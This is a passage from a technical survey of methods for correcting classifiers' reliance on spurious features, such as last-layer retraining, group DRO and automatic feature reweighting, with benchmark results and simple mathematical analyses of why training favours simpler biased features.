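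Retraining the last layer is older than DFR. In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2020), Kang and colleagues found that when some classes are much rarer than others, standard training produces features that can tell the rare classes apart, and correcting the last layer is enough to use them. Menon and colleagues, in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation* (2021), retrained the classifier to correct bias between groups, but reused the training data. Rosenfeld and colleagues, in *Domain-Adjusted Regression* (2022), found that standard training may already learn good enough features for data from unfamiliar sources. They called refitting the last layer on the new source "cheating", since their problem allows no access to that source's data, and proposed a different method. DFR added equal groups and held-out data, and both matter. When Kirichenko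 and colleagues applied Kang's retraining, which balances classes rather than groups and reuses training data, it reached only 74.5% on Waterbirds and 52.9% on CelebA.

### Results on the benchmarks

The usual standard of comparison is *group DRO* (group distributionally robust optimisation), which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in the same paper as Waterbirds. It trains the whole network on the loss of whichever group is worst off. With θ for all the network's parameters and n_g for the number of training examples in group g, it seeks

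min over θ of max over g of [average loss in group g + C/√n_g]

The term C/√n_g adds more to the loss of smaller groups, because networks generalise less well to them. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it while that group's loss is high. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. It also needs strong regularisation or *early stopping*, which means using the version of the network that did best on validation data during training. Otherwise the network can lower its worst-group training loss by memorising the small groups.

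The table shows results from Kirichenko and colleagues. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then mean accuracy weighted by the groups' shares of the training data.

| Dataset | Standard training | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% / 98.1% | 92.9% / 94.2% | 91.4% / 93.5% |
| CelebA | 46.9% / 95.3% | 88.3% / 91.3% | 88.9% / 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% / 82.8% | 74.7% / 82.1% | 77.7% / 81.4% |
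| CivilComments | 55.6% / 92.1% | 70.1% / 87.2% | 69.9% / 88.9% |

(CivilComments here has 16 overlapping groups, one for each pairing of a label with one of eight identities, so the figures are lower than those for the four-group version.)

DFR does better than group DRO on Waterbirds, about as well on CelebA and CivilComments, and three points worse on MultiNLI. It uses group labels only for the validation set. But it fits weights on that data, which group DRO uses only to choose settings, so the two methods do not learn from the same examples.

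Retraining the last layer also lowers mean accuracy, by 3.9 points on Waterbirds, 4.0 on CelebA, 0.7 on MultiNLI and 4.9 on CivilComments. Some loss is expected, because the spurious feature helps on data where the groups appear in the same proportions as in training. Group DRO lowers mean accuracy by similar amounts, from 1.4 points on MultiNLI to 4.6 on Waterbirds.

Group DRO's lead over DFR on MultiNLI seems to come from how DFR fits the last layer, not from features that the encoder lacks. Nguyen and colleagues took one encoder with standard training and fitted its last layer in three ways. Worst-group accuracy was 64.0% with equal subsets, 67.0% with reweighted examples, and 78.0% with group DRO applied to the last layer alone. The last result matches group DRO on the whole network.

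Nguyen and colleagues also compared retraining the last layer with retraining the whole network, in both cases using group DRO on a held-out 30% of the training data.

| Dataset | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.2% | 79.8% |
| CelebA | 90.4% | 78.3% |
| MultiNLI | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| CivilComments | 69.1% | 69.1% |

Restricting the correction to the last layer helped on three datasets, presumably because a linear layer has much less capacity to memorise a small group.

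Even a linear layer may be hard to fit well when balanced data are very scarce. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested correction methods with 800 training images, a correlation strength of 98% and only 8 images in each minority group. DFR cuts every group to the size of the smallest, so it would have as few as 32 images to fit. Delzer and Bender warn that so few images may not represent their groups, in which case refitting might not improve accuracy on new images. They also had only two validation images per minority group, too few to choose settings reliably. In their tests, correction methods that use explanations of the network's decisions generally outperformed both DFR and group DRO.

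### Is it the retraining or the balance?

DFR fits a new last layer on held-out data and also makes the groups in that data equal in size. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of these two changes in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, prompted by earlier reports that retraining helps even when the held-out data are as unbalanced as the training data.

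The initial hypothesis was that retraining itself reduces the bias. In *neural collapse*, the feature vectors of all training examples in a class move towards the class average. Majority groups dominate that average, so the last layer would become biased. The feature vectors of held-out examples would not have collapsed, so a new layer fitted to them might find the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, which can be fairer to small groups.

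The measurements did not support this. The spread within classes, relative to the distance between them, fell in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant, even after more than three times the usual training. New last layers were still far from the widest-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. Correlations between a group's margin and its test accuracy were also low, below 0.3 on Waterbirds and around zero on CivilComments.

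Hill and colleagues then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training set and the held-out set. Retraining clearly helped only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it hurt when the held-out set was worse balanced. A last layer retrained at a given ratio also scored about as well as a whole network trained at that ratio. Across ratios, the two scores correlated above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

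Fresh data therefore helps little without better balance, although balance works much better with fresh data, as the comparison of refitting methods showed. On MultiNLI, however, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size, which may be another reason for DFR's weaker result there. The next section covers how far the balance can be improved without knowing the groups.

### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet

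Each benchmark has one known spurious feature, and its makers chose or built it to show that feature's effect. Kirichenko and colleagues also applied DFR to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, whose photographs contain many unplanned correlations.

The background experiments used ImageNet-9, which sorts a subset of ImageNet's pictures into nine broad classes. One version, Mixed-Rand, pastes each object onto a randomly chosen background, so the background no longer predicts the class. A last layer fitted on 45,000 ordinary pictures was 92% accurate on objects against plain black but 86% accurate on Mixed-Rand. The encoder could evidently recognise many objects that the classifier got wrong when the background was misleading.

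Fitting the last layer on Mixed-Rand pictures instead improved accuracy on random backgrounds, on black ones, and on paintings used as backgrounds, which were not used in the fitting. The share of pictures that kept their predicted class when the background changed rose from 87.5% to 92.4%. Adding ordinary pictures to the fit raised this share to 93.1% and left only a small loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures, which remained because the background helps predict the class in them. The gain was small on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, because backgrounds are not the main difficulty there.

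The texture test shows more of the limits of retraining only the last layer. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos and colleagues made pictures whose shape and texture point to different classes, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. *Shape bias* is the share of these pictures that a network classifies by shape. People mostly classify them by shape, while ImageNet networks mostly use texture. They also produced Stylized ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting, which removes the original texture but keeps the shape.

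Kirichenko and colleagues took a network trained on ordinary ImageNet, kept its encoder, and trained new last layers on the stylised pictures, either alone or mixed with ordinary ones. The table compares the results with those of networks that had all their layers trained on the same data.

| What trained, and on which pictures | Shape bias | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network, ordinary | 21.4% | 76.0% |
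| Last layer only, stylised | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| Whole network, stylised | 81.4% | 60.3% |
| Last layer only, both | 30.6% | 74.5% |
| Whole network, both | 34.7% | 74.6% |

Retraining the last layer on stylised pictures alone raised shape bias by 12.6 points, about a fifth of the 60-point gain from training the whole network. The gain was probably smaller because the encoder had learned from photographs in which texture predicts the class well, and so represented shape incompletely or in directions that also respond to texture. Reweighting the encoder's features cannot supply missing information about shape, and cannot always separate shape from texture.

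However, the gap is an inexact measure of the encoder's deficiency. The network trained only on stylised pictures had no useful textures to learn from, so its representations of both texture and shape differ. Training the whole network on both kinds of picture gave a shape bias of only 34.7%, four points more than the last layer achieved alone. Most of the 60-point change therefore depended on removing ordinary textures from the training pictures, not just on letting the encoder learn about shape.

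An encoder can also improve without raising the network's shape bias. Geirhos and colleagues trained another network on both kinds of picture and then fine-tuned it on ordinary ones. Its shape bias was 20.5%, slightly lower than the ordinary network's, but it did better on every test of accuracy and transferred better to outlining objects. Kirichenko and colleagues take this to mean that its encoder had learned better shape features but its last layer still favoured texture.

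Results on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs degraded by noise, blur and other corruptions, give clearer evidence that some kinds of robustness require different features from the encoder. The ordinary network was 39.8% accurate on these photographs. Retraining its last layer on both kinds of picture raised accuracy to 40.7%, while training the whole network on the same pictures raised it to 45.7%. On ImageNet-R, retraining the last layer achieved most of the gain, raising accuracy from 23.8% to 27.2%, compared with 27.6% for training the whole network.

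### Does group DRO produce a better encoder?

DFR nearly matches group DRO on most benchmarks, so what does group DRO gain by training all the other layers? Izmailov and colleagues trained encoders with both methods, using early stopping for group DRO, and then used DFR to train a new last layer for each. The table shows worst-group accuracy before and after this step.

| Dataset | Standard, before → after | Group DRO, before → after |
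|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9% → 91.1% | 90.7% → 89.9% |
| CelebA | 44.0% → 89.4% | 90.6% → 91.1% |
| FMOW | 31.4% → 41.6% | 33.1% → 42.5% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% → 72.6% | 73.5% → 73.3% |
| CivilComments (four groups) | 61.0% → 78.8% | 80.4% → 77.3% |

(The main text of the paper gives slightly different figures for Waterbirds: 68.8% and 90.6% before retraining, and 91.1% and 90.0% after.)

On Waterbirds, group DRO's lead of almost 22 points over standard training disappeared once both networks had a retrained last layer. The same happened with two simpler methods, which draw either every class or every group equally often during training. After retraining, no method beat standard training by more than about two points on any dataset. Group DRO could not run on a sixth dataset, the chest X-rays of CXR-14, because its training images have no group labels.

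Izmailov and colleagues infer that group DRO succeeds mainly by weighting the features better in the last layer rather than by representing the core feature better. If its encoder did represent the core feature much better, the improvement should be visible after retraining the last layer. They add that DFR did not improve the best group DRO networks, whose last layers must already have been close to the best available, except on FMOW. The validation and test images in FMOW are more recent than the training images, so retraining also adapts the last layer to newer images.

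Runs without early stopping fit the same explanation. On Waterbirds, group DRO scored 68.5% when trained to the end, and retraining the last layer raised this to 88.2%. This suggests that most of the drop late in training came from the last layer, although the encoder seems to have become slightly worse too.

Nguyen and colleagues found a similar result on Waterbirds with their own retraining method, reaching 90.2% with an encoder from standard training and 88.6% with one from group DRO. This agreement is weak evidence by itself, because most of the bird features come from pretraining. CelebA and MultiNLI are stronger tests of the claim, and the two training methods also end within two points of each other on those datasets.

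These results show that a better last layer is enough to match group DRO, but not that group DRO gets its own advantage that way. In the toy example, the encoder outputs (c, s), for bird and background, and the last layer has biased weights (1, 2). If group DRO kept those weights but changed the encoder's output to (c, 0.1s), the score would be c + 0.2s, which is right for every bird. The whole improvement would then be in the encoder. But after retraining the last layer on balanced data, both networks would be perfect, because c is equally readable from both encoders, and we would wrongly conclude from the comparison that group DRO's improvement was in the last layer.

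Two encoders can therefore make the core feature equally decodable but differ in how strongly they represent the spurious feature. This difference matters if someone fits a last layer on biased data again, because the layer has less spurious signal to use when the encoder represents the background weakly.

The measurement is also too coarse to detect small differences. On CivilComments, DFR lowered the group DRO network's score from 80.4% to 77.3%. DFR did not change the encoder, so the encoder's features can support at least 80.4%, and DFR underestimated them by at least three points. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that DFR does not always find the best linear classifier. An error of three points is larger than most of the remaining differences between the training methods, so the table rules out a large advantage in core decodability for group DRO's encoders, but they could still have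 a modest one.

To find where group DRO's own gain comes from, one would have to swap only the background, as in the earlier test of use, and compare the two encoders with their original last layers.

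## Can the last layer be corrected without group labels?

Deep feature reweighting needs a group label for every held-out example, so someone must notice the spurious feature and then label it by hand. For CelebA, this labelling means recording the sex of every person in the held-out photographs. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) point out in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* that people often do not know the groups ahead of time, and that cost, privacy and fairness concerns can make labelling difficult.

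Some researchers balance only the classes instead, and others use the first network's behaviour to guess which examples belong to minority groups. Most of these methods still need a few group labels, because researchers choose the settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels.

### Balancing only the classes

LaBonte and colleagues refitted the last layer on half of the validation set, sampling each class equally often and ignoring the groups. They tuned no settings, so this method used no group labels at any stage. The table shows worst-group accuracies.

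| Data for the new last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refitting | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Held-out, unbalanced | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Held-out, balanced by class | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Held-out, balanced by group | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

(The network in the first row learned from the training and held-out data together, with balanced classes.)

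The Waterbirds validation set already splits each kind of bird evenly between land and water, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. The Waterbirds result is therefore not a real test of correcting the last layer without group labels. In MultiNLI, the three classes are already equally common, so class balancing changes nothing.

The group counts explain much of the difference between the other two datasets. In CivilComments, class balancing raises toxic comments that mention a group of people from 7% to 29% of the data, and every group then makes up at least 19%. In CelebA, it raises blond men from 0.9% to only about 3%.

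LaBonte and colleagues also varied the number of worst-group examples while keeping the classes balanced and the total fixed. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 61.1% with a fortieth of the blond men needed for full group balance, 78.2% with a quarter of them and 88.7% with all of them. On CivilComments, the same change raised worst-group accuracy only from 75.3% to 76.1%. The last layer's fault on CivilComments therefore seems to come mostly from the rarity of toxic comments, not from the correlation between toxicity and mentions of demographic groups.

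If a class is rare, the obvious remedy is to weight its examples by the ratio of the class sizes. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that this is too little when held-out data are limited. Let π be the rare class's share of the data, and let δ be the number of entries in the feature vector divided by the number of held-out examples. For two classes with normally distributed features and a squared loss, the weight that makes the two error rates equal is

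ρ = (1 − π)/π + [(1 − π)/π − 1] · δ/(2π − δ)

With π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the ratio of class sizes is 4, but the best weight is 7. If δ is 2π or more, no weight makes the error rates equal. Discarding examples from the larger class also equalises the error rates, but both classes then have more errors because the layer has less data to learn from. Smaller held-out sets also needed larger weights in tests on photographs. The formula is for classes, though Stromberg and colleagues note that their framework also allows weights on groups.

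### Held-out data that keep the correlation

A validation set is not always available, so LaBonte and colleagues also split the training set in two. They trained the network on the larger part and refitted its last layer on the smaller one, balancing the classes in both steps. The two parts have the same spurious correlation. For comparison, they refitted the last layer on data the network had already seen.

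| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refitting | 72.6% | 66.3% | 60.2% | 67.4% |
| Refitted on reused data | 71.0% | 66.9% | 61.9% | 67.0% |
| Refitted on held-out data | 77.4% | 73.0% | 77.9% | 63.0% |

The last row gives the best result from four split sizes. When the held-out part was fixed at 5% of the data, the gains on CelebA and CivilComments remained, but the gain on Waterbirds disappeared (72.4%). This is unsurprising, since 5% of the Waterbirds training set contains about three waterbirds on land.

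Reused and held-out data have the same class balance and the same correlation here, so balance cannot explain why held-out data worked so much better on CivilComments. Part of the problem with the old last layer must have been overfitting to memorised examples.

Hill and colleagues show that this overfitting depends on how the first network was trained. LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes by sampling rare ones more often. Training the whole network this way can considerably lower worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments. Hill and colleagues compared this method with other ways of balancing. Without class balancing at either stage, retraining the last layer never clearly beat training the whole network on all the data. With class balancing, retraining brought poorly trained networks up to about the level of the best whole-network training, and clearly exceeded that level in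 only three combinations of methods.

The two results are compatible. Repeating the rare class many times presumably leads the network to memorise it, and a new last layer can undo much of the damage. But the damage is largely a side effect of balancing classes this way, so it does not explain why standard training leads networks to rely on spurious features.

### Choosing examples by disagreement

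LaBonte and colleagues' second method, *selective last-layer finetuning* (SELF), looks for held-out examples likely to come from minority groups. Its most successful version selects the 20, 100 or 500 examples on which the trained network's outputs differ most from those of a copy saved earlier in training. People then supply class labels for those examples only. SELF then finetunes the existing last layer on them, sampling each class equally often.

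The toy example shows why disagreement can reveal minority examples. Suppose both versions of the network have the same encoder output (c, s), for bird and background, but one has last-layer weights (1, 2) and the other (2, 1). Both give a waterbird on water a score of 3, but a waterbird on land gets −1 from the first and +1 from the second. LaBonte and colleagues prove a general form of this result, assuming that the two versions share their features and that their core and spurious weights have the same sum. Either version can be the one that relies more on the background. This is an advantage over methods that look only for early errors, which do not always reveal minority groups.

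SELF reached 93.0% on Waterbirds, 83.9% on CelebA, 79.1% on CivilComments and 70.7% on MultiNLI, within about three points of group-balanced refitting on every dataset. It uses group labels to choose its settings, but it worked well with only 1% of them, which is six examples on Waterbirds.

Better group balance does not fully explain these results. On CelebA, blond men made up only 2% of the examples chosen by disagreement. When LaBonte and colleagues chose misclassified examples, blond men made up 25%, yet worst-group accuracy was about the same (83.0%). Even random selection reached 80.2% on average, well above the 73.7% from refitting on the whole class-balanced set. But the results of random selection varied widely between runs, and its settings were tuned with group labels, while those of the plain refit were not.

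On CivilComments, choosing misclassified examples did badly (62.7%), although half of the chosen comments came from the worst group. After the adjustment, the last layer classified only 0.4% of these comments correctly. LaBonte and colleagues conclude that the last layer could not fit them without changes to the encoder's features. Some of the comments may also have wrong labels, because this method selects mislabelled examples as well as difficult ones.

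### Weighting examples by the first network's errors

*Automatic feature reweighting* (AFR), from Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, keeps all the held-out examples but gives more weight to those on which the first network does badly. It trains the network on 80% of the training data in the standard way and refits the last layer on the other 20%, which has the same correlation. Let pᵢ be the probability that the first network assigns to the correct label of held-out example i, and let βᵢ be one divided by the number of held-out examples in its class. The example's weight is

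μᵢ = βᵢ exp(−γpᵢ) / Σⱼ βⱼ exp(−γpⱼ)

The new last layer minimises the weighted loss plus a penalty on the squared distance from the old weights. At γ = 0 the method only balances the classes. At γ = 4.4, an example with a probability of 0.1 gets about 50 times the weight of a same-class example with a probability of 0.99. On Waterbirds this setting gave each group between 15% and 31% of the total weight, although individual groups make up between 1% and 73% of the training images.

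| Worst-group accuracy | Standard training | AFR | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 90.4% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 82.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 73.4% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments (16 groups) | 57.4% | 68.7% | 70.1% |
| Chest X-rays | 4.4% | 56.0% | 59.8% |

In the X-ray task, the network must detect pneumonia, and the spurious feature is which of two collections an image comes from. AFR raised worst-group accuracy by more than 50 points without changing the encoder, so the old last layer caused most of the poor worst-group accuracy. But mean accuracy fell from 95.3% to 70.1%.

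AFR needs few group labels to choose γ and the penalty strength. On Waterbirds, it nearly matched its best result with five labelled examples, while DFR fitted to the same five did worse than standard training. With many labels, DFR can outperform AFR, as it does on CelebA.

The shortfall on CelebA comes mainly from failing to pick out the minority group. The second-worst group is about 14 times as large as the worst, so it receives most of the extra weight at any γ. Qiu and colleagues trained a separate neural network to find the most balanced weights it could from the first network's predictions and the class labels, but this also failed because those predictions do not contain enough information to separate the groups. With weights based on the true groups, the same encoder and held-out data reached 86%.

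Other signals might fill this gap. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) applies a fixed perturbation to the training inputs and records which predictions change. Predictions for minority examples change far more often, even when the network classifies the whole training set correctly. Using this signal to rebalance the training data raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using true group labels, though the method retrains the whole network. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) uses distances between feature vectors. Most waterbirds are pictured on water, so the feature vector of a waterbird on land may be closer to the landbird average than to the waterbird average. This method works only if the spurious feature is strong enough.

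The standard benchmarks may also make minority groups unusually easy to find. In *Rethinking Debiasing*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured the share of examples whose value of the spurious feature substantially changes the probabilities of the labels. The share was 100% in the benchmarks, 8% in COCO, a large collection of internet photographs in which skateboards tend to appear with men, and 15% in COMPAS, a set of risk scores for convicted criminals. They found that methods that infer the bias from a biased helper network fail on data like COCO and COMPAS. If few examples carry the misleading feature, most of the helper's errors are probably ordinary mistakes. AFR might well have the same problem, since it also relies on a network's errors.

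### Adding a fairness penalty

Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, change what the last layer minimises. Their method does need the sensitive attribute, such as sex, for every example used in the fitting, but not when the classifier is in use. They retrain the last layer on group-balanced data with an added penalty for unequal treatment. To make accuracy equal for men and women, for example, they minimise

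L + α·|L_men − L_women|

where L is the weighted classification loss, the other two terms are the average losses for each sex, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Another version penalises differences in error rates between people with the same true label, a standard known as *equalised odds*. The table shows the largest such difference on CelebA, in percentage points.

| What they trained | Gap, training data | Gap, test data | Test accuracy |
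|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, with penalty | 0.0 | 49.9 | 91.4% |
| Last layer, balanced data | 10.0 | 20.7 | 90.8% |
| Last layer, unbalanced data, with penalty | 17.7 | 15.3 | 90.1% |
| Last layer, balanced data, with penalty | 3.1 | 10.7 | 89.2% |

The whole network classified all its training images correctly, so it had no gap on them. A fairness penalty has no effect on a network that has memorised its training data, whichever features the network uses. Restricting the penalty to the last layer avoided most of this problem but lowered accuracy by about two points.

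The gap in the last row still more than tripled between training and test data. The balanced set contains 1,569 images per group, including every image of a blond man in the training and validation sets. The encoder had already trained on 1,387 of those images of blond men, so memorisation may explain part of the increase. Fitting on validation images alone, as in the third row, produced no increase.

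Mao and colleagues also tested the encoder on hair cut out of photographs and placed on grey. With a last layer fitted on 428 of these images, worst-group accuracy was 86.3%, slightly better than the 82.7% from an encoder trained on balanced data. This supports the earlier finding that an encoder can learn hair colour from biased data. However, like the test with birds on grey, this test did not use complete pictures.

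Mao and colleagues also dealt with the overfitting by applying the penalty to one block of earlier layers and freezing the rest, and the first block usually gave the best results. A successful last-layer correction therefore does not prove that the last layer was the only place to make it.

### Spurious directions in a frozen encoder

One method that needs no group labels rescales the encoder's output before fitting the last layer. A common penalty in logistic regression grows with the square of each weight. If the background varies five times as much as the bird in the feature vector, it can move the score equally far with a fifth of the weight, so it incurs a smaller penalty. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* removes this advantage by *whitening*, a transformation that makes the features uncorrelated and gives every direction the same variance. DFR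 rescales each entry separately, which leaves the entries correlated, so a background spread over many entries can still form a direction with high variance.

In a simulation with a correlation strength of 0.9, an ordinary fit relied heavily on the spurious feature and used random noise to fit the minority examples. Whitening gave nearly perfect worst-group accuracy when there were fewer noise entries than examples, and still helped considerably when there were more. The paper derives the weights for the case with more noise entries. With the simulation's settings and both features on the same scale, they are about 0.97 for the core feature and 0.02 for the spurious one, and both approach 0.5 as the correlation approaches 1. Whitening therefore removes the advantage of a feature that varies more, but still needs minority examples to show which feature determines the label.

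Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, try to identify the spurious directions themselves, using only class labels on a held-out set:

1. For each class, cut patches from the images that the network assigns to it, and factor their activations into a small set of directions, or "concepts", that combine with non-negative weights.
2. Take the misclassified images and shift their activations in the direction that most reduces the loss.
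3. Record which concepts this shift adds to images that the network wrongly left out of the class, and which it removes from images that it wrongly included.
4. Score each concept by the average of these two rates.

The reasoning is that an image of a waterbird misclassified as a landbird still shows a waterbird, so the concept missing from its activations is more likely to be water. Because the activations come from just before the last layer, with two classes the shift always follows the difference between the classes' last-layer weights. The score therefore picks out concepts that align with this difference but are missing from the misclassified images' activations. If the encoder failed to detect the bird in those images, a core concept could also get a high score.

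On Waterbirds, concepts scoring above 0.55 consisted mainly of background, and their correlation with the true background label averaged 0.39, compared with 0.15 for other concepts. Suppressing the highest-scoring concepts at inference, without changing the network's parameters, raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17.9 points. Vitry and colleagues chose the 0.55 threshold by checking it against known spurious features, so the Waterbirds result is not entirely free of group information.

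On CelebA the gain was up to 10.4 points, but the selected concepts correlated only weakly with sex (0.16 on average, compared with 0.12 for the other concepts). Vitry and colleagues suggest that concepts built from small patches may not capture an attribute as broad as sex. The network may also rely on spurious features that the dataset's group labels do not record.

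## Why does training give bias features so much weight?

Fitting a new last layer on balanced data can correct the weights, but it is less clear why standard training gives the spurious feature too much weight when only the core feature predicts every label. The most detailed explanation comes from small artificial models, which learn the spurious feature first because it is simpler. This removes most of the error that would have driven them to learn the core feature. By the time they have learned the core feature too, the loss is low and the spurious weight is still helping to reduce it.

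### Features made of bits

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, built a dataset in which they could set the complexity of each feature. (GuanWen Qiu is not the Qiu of automatic feature reweighting.) Each input is a string of n bits, each +1 or −1. A core function of some of the bits always equals the label. A spurious function of other bits agrees with the label with probability λ, and the remaining bits are noise.

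Qiu and colleagues used two kinds of function. A *parity* is the product of d bits. Even someone who knows all but one of the bits cannot predict it better than chance, and the time a network needs to learn it grows exponentially with d. A *staircase* is the sign of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + …, up to the product of all d bits. A network can learn it one term at a time, which is much faster. Qiu and colleagues consider staircases closer to real data because the learning curves for staircases look more like those for real data.

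Complexity here means how long gradient training takes to learn a function, whereas Shah and colleagues measured it by the number of straight pieces in a decision boundary. In most experiments, a two-layer network with 100 hidden neurons received new examples at every step, so it could not lower its loss by memorising them.

### The head start

The gradient on a weight at the start of training shows how quickly that weight will begin to grow. If a hidden neuron's input weights are all +1, the neuron is active when most of the bits are +1. The gradient on one bit's weight then depends on the average product of the label and that bit over the inputs that activate the neuron.

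If the bit belongs to a core parity of d_c bits, label times bit equals the product of the other d_c − 1 bits. The gradient therefore depends on how strongly a majority vote of all n bits correlates with that product. This correlation shrinks by a factor of roughly √n for every bit added to the product, so a longer parity gives a much weaker signal. The same reasoning applies to a spurious parity of d_s bits, except that the label contradicts it in a share 1 − λ of the examples. Compared with the gradient on a noise bit, the extra gradient is

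spurious bit: (λ − ½) · |ξ(d_s − 1) − ξ(d_s + 1)|

core bit: ½ · |ξ(d_c − 1) − ξ(d_c + 1)|

where ξ(k) is the correlation between the majority vote and a product of k bits.

With 21 bits, a spurious parity of 4 bits and a core parity of 10, these formulas make the spurious gradient about 16 times as large as the core gradient at λ = 0.9. The spurious gradient is larger whenever λ exceeds about 0.52, or about 0.82 if the spurious parity has 8 bits. A spurious feature much simpler than the core feature therefore needs only a weak correlation to have the larger gradient, and the correlation it needs becomes stronger as the two features get closer in complexity.

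*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* derives a similar condition for a linearised network, which approximates the output as a linear function of the weights. The network at first learns the spurious feature faster than the core one when β_s(2λ − 1) > β_c, where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features. The expected loss is then, for a time, above ln 2 (the loss of an even guess) on minority examples and below it on majority examples. The paper also tracked a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds images of landbirds on land. The network's output for the background alone levelled off much sooner than its output for the bird alone.

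### How one feature slows the other

Suppose the network has learned the spurious function and nothing else. Its score is then +g or −g, depending on the value of that function. With φ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the logistic function that turns a score into a probability, the average loss is

−λ ln φ(g) − (1 − λ) ln φ(−g)

Setting the derivative to zero gives φ(g) = λ, or g = ln(λ/(1 − λ)). With the spurious feature alone, the network therefore does best when its predicted probability equals the feature's true reliability. At λ = 0.95, the score g is about 2.9, which corresponds to a probability of 95%.

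In logistic regression, an example's pull on the weights is proportional to the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. A majority example now pulls with strength 1 − λ and a minority example with strength λ. Weighted by their shares of the data, the two groups together pull on the core feature with strength

λ(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)λ = 2λ(1 − λ)

Without a spurious correlation, each example would contribute ½ to the core gradient at this stage. Learning the spurious feature therefore multiplies the core gradient by 4λ(1 − λ). This factor is 0.64 at λ = 0.8, 0.19 at 0.95 and about 0.04 at 0.99. It is zero at λ = 1, which is consistent with the Dominoes results.

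The two groups now contribute equally to the remaining gradient on the core weights, although one may be 19 times as large as the other. This gradient is the one balanced data would give, multiplied by a small number. This helps explain why an encoder can still learn the core feature from biased data if it is trained for long enough.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) had already introduced the term *gradient starvation* for when frequent features reduce the gradient for rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrated this with points in a plane and a network of 500 hidden neurons. With the original points, the network used both axes to separate the classes. After a small shift of the points made the classes separable by a straight line, it used only the horizontal axis.

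In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, the network took longer to learn the core function when the spurious function was simpler or λ was higher. Even a spurious function almost as complex as the core one caused a noticeable delay. The delay changed little until λ reached about 0.8, then rose steeply. But even at λ = 0.99, the network eventually learned the core function perfectly.

That depended on an unlimited supply of new examples. When Qiu and colleagues trained on a fixed set, many of the parity runs ended with a low core correlation, which is how closely the network's answers correlate with the core function on balanced data. Presumably the network memorised the minority examples before it learned the core function, and too little loss then remained to drive further learning. In that case, slow learning of the core function leaves a permanent fault in the encoder. Pretrained networks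 were much less sensitive to λ and to the complexity of the spurious feature.

### The weight that remains

Now suppose the encoder represents both features perfectly. Let the last layer give the core feature a weight γc and the spurious feature a weight γs, each feature being +1 or −1 as in the toy example. A majority example gets a score of γc + γs in favour of its correct label, and a minority example gets γc − γs. These scores are the examples' *margins*, and the average loss is

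−λ ln φ(γc + γs) − (1 − λ) ln φ(γc − γs)

For any fixed γc, this loss has a single minimum in γs. The table gives its position at λ = 0.95.

| Core weight γc | Best spurious weight γs | Margin of minority examples | Probability of their correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.94 | −2.94 | 5% |
| 1 | 2.17 | −1.17 | 24% |
| 2 | 1.75 | +0.25 | 56% |
| 3 | 1.57 | +1.43 | 81% |
| 5 | 1.49 | +3.51 | 97% |

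In the second row, the weights are close to the toy example's (1, 2). A last layer with these weights misclassifies every minority example, yet no other spurious weight gives a lower training loss at γc = 1. At γc = 2, the minority examples are barely on the correct side of the decision boundary. They cross it at γc = ½ ln((3λ − 1)/(1 − λ)), which is 1.81 at λ = 0.95 and 2.64 at λ = 0.99.

The spurious weight helps by raising the network's confidence on the 95% of examples where the spurious feature predicts the correct label. This benefit outweighs the harm on the other 5% until the core weight is large enough to make the network confident on its own. Anything that keeps the core weight small, such as slow learning, a weight penalty or a noisy core feature, therefore keeps the network dependent on the spurious feature.

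On balanced data, the loss is the same for γs and −γs, so the best spurious weight is zero for every γc. Last-layer retraining makes this correction. Partial balance also helps a good deal. At γc = 2, the best spurious weight is 2.92 with 1% minority examples, 1.75 with 5%, 0.79 with 20% and 0 with 50%. Qiu and colleagues also found that the first small amount of balanced data brought the largest improvement.

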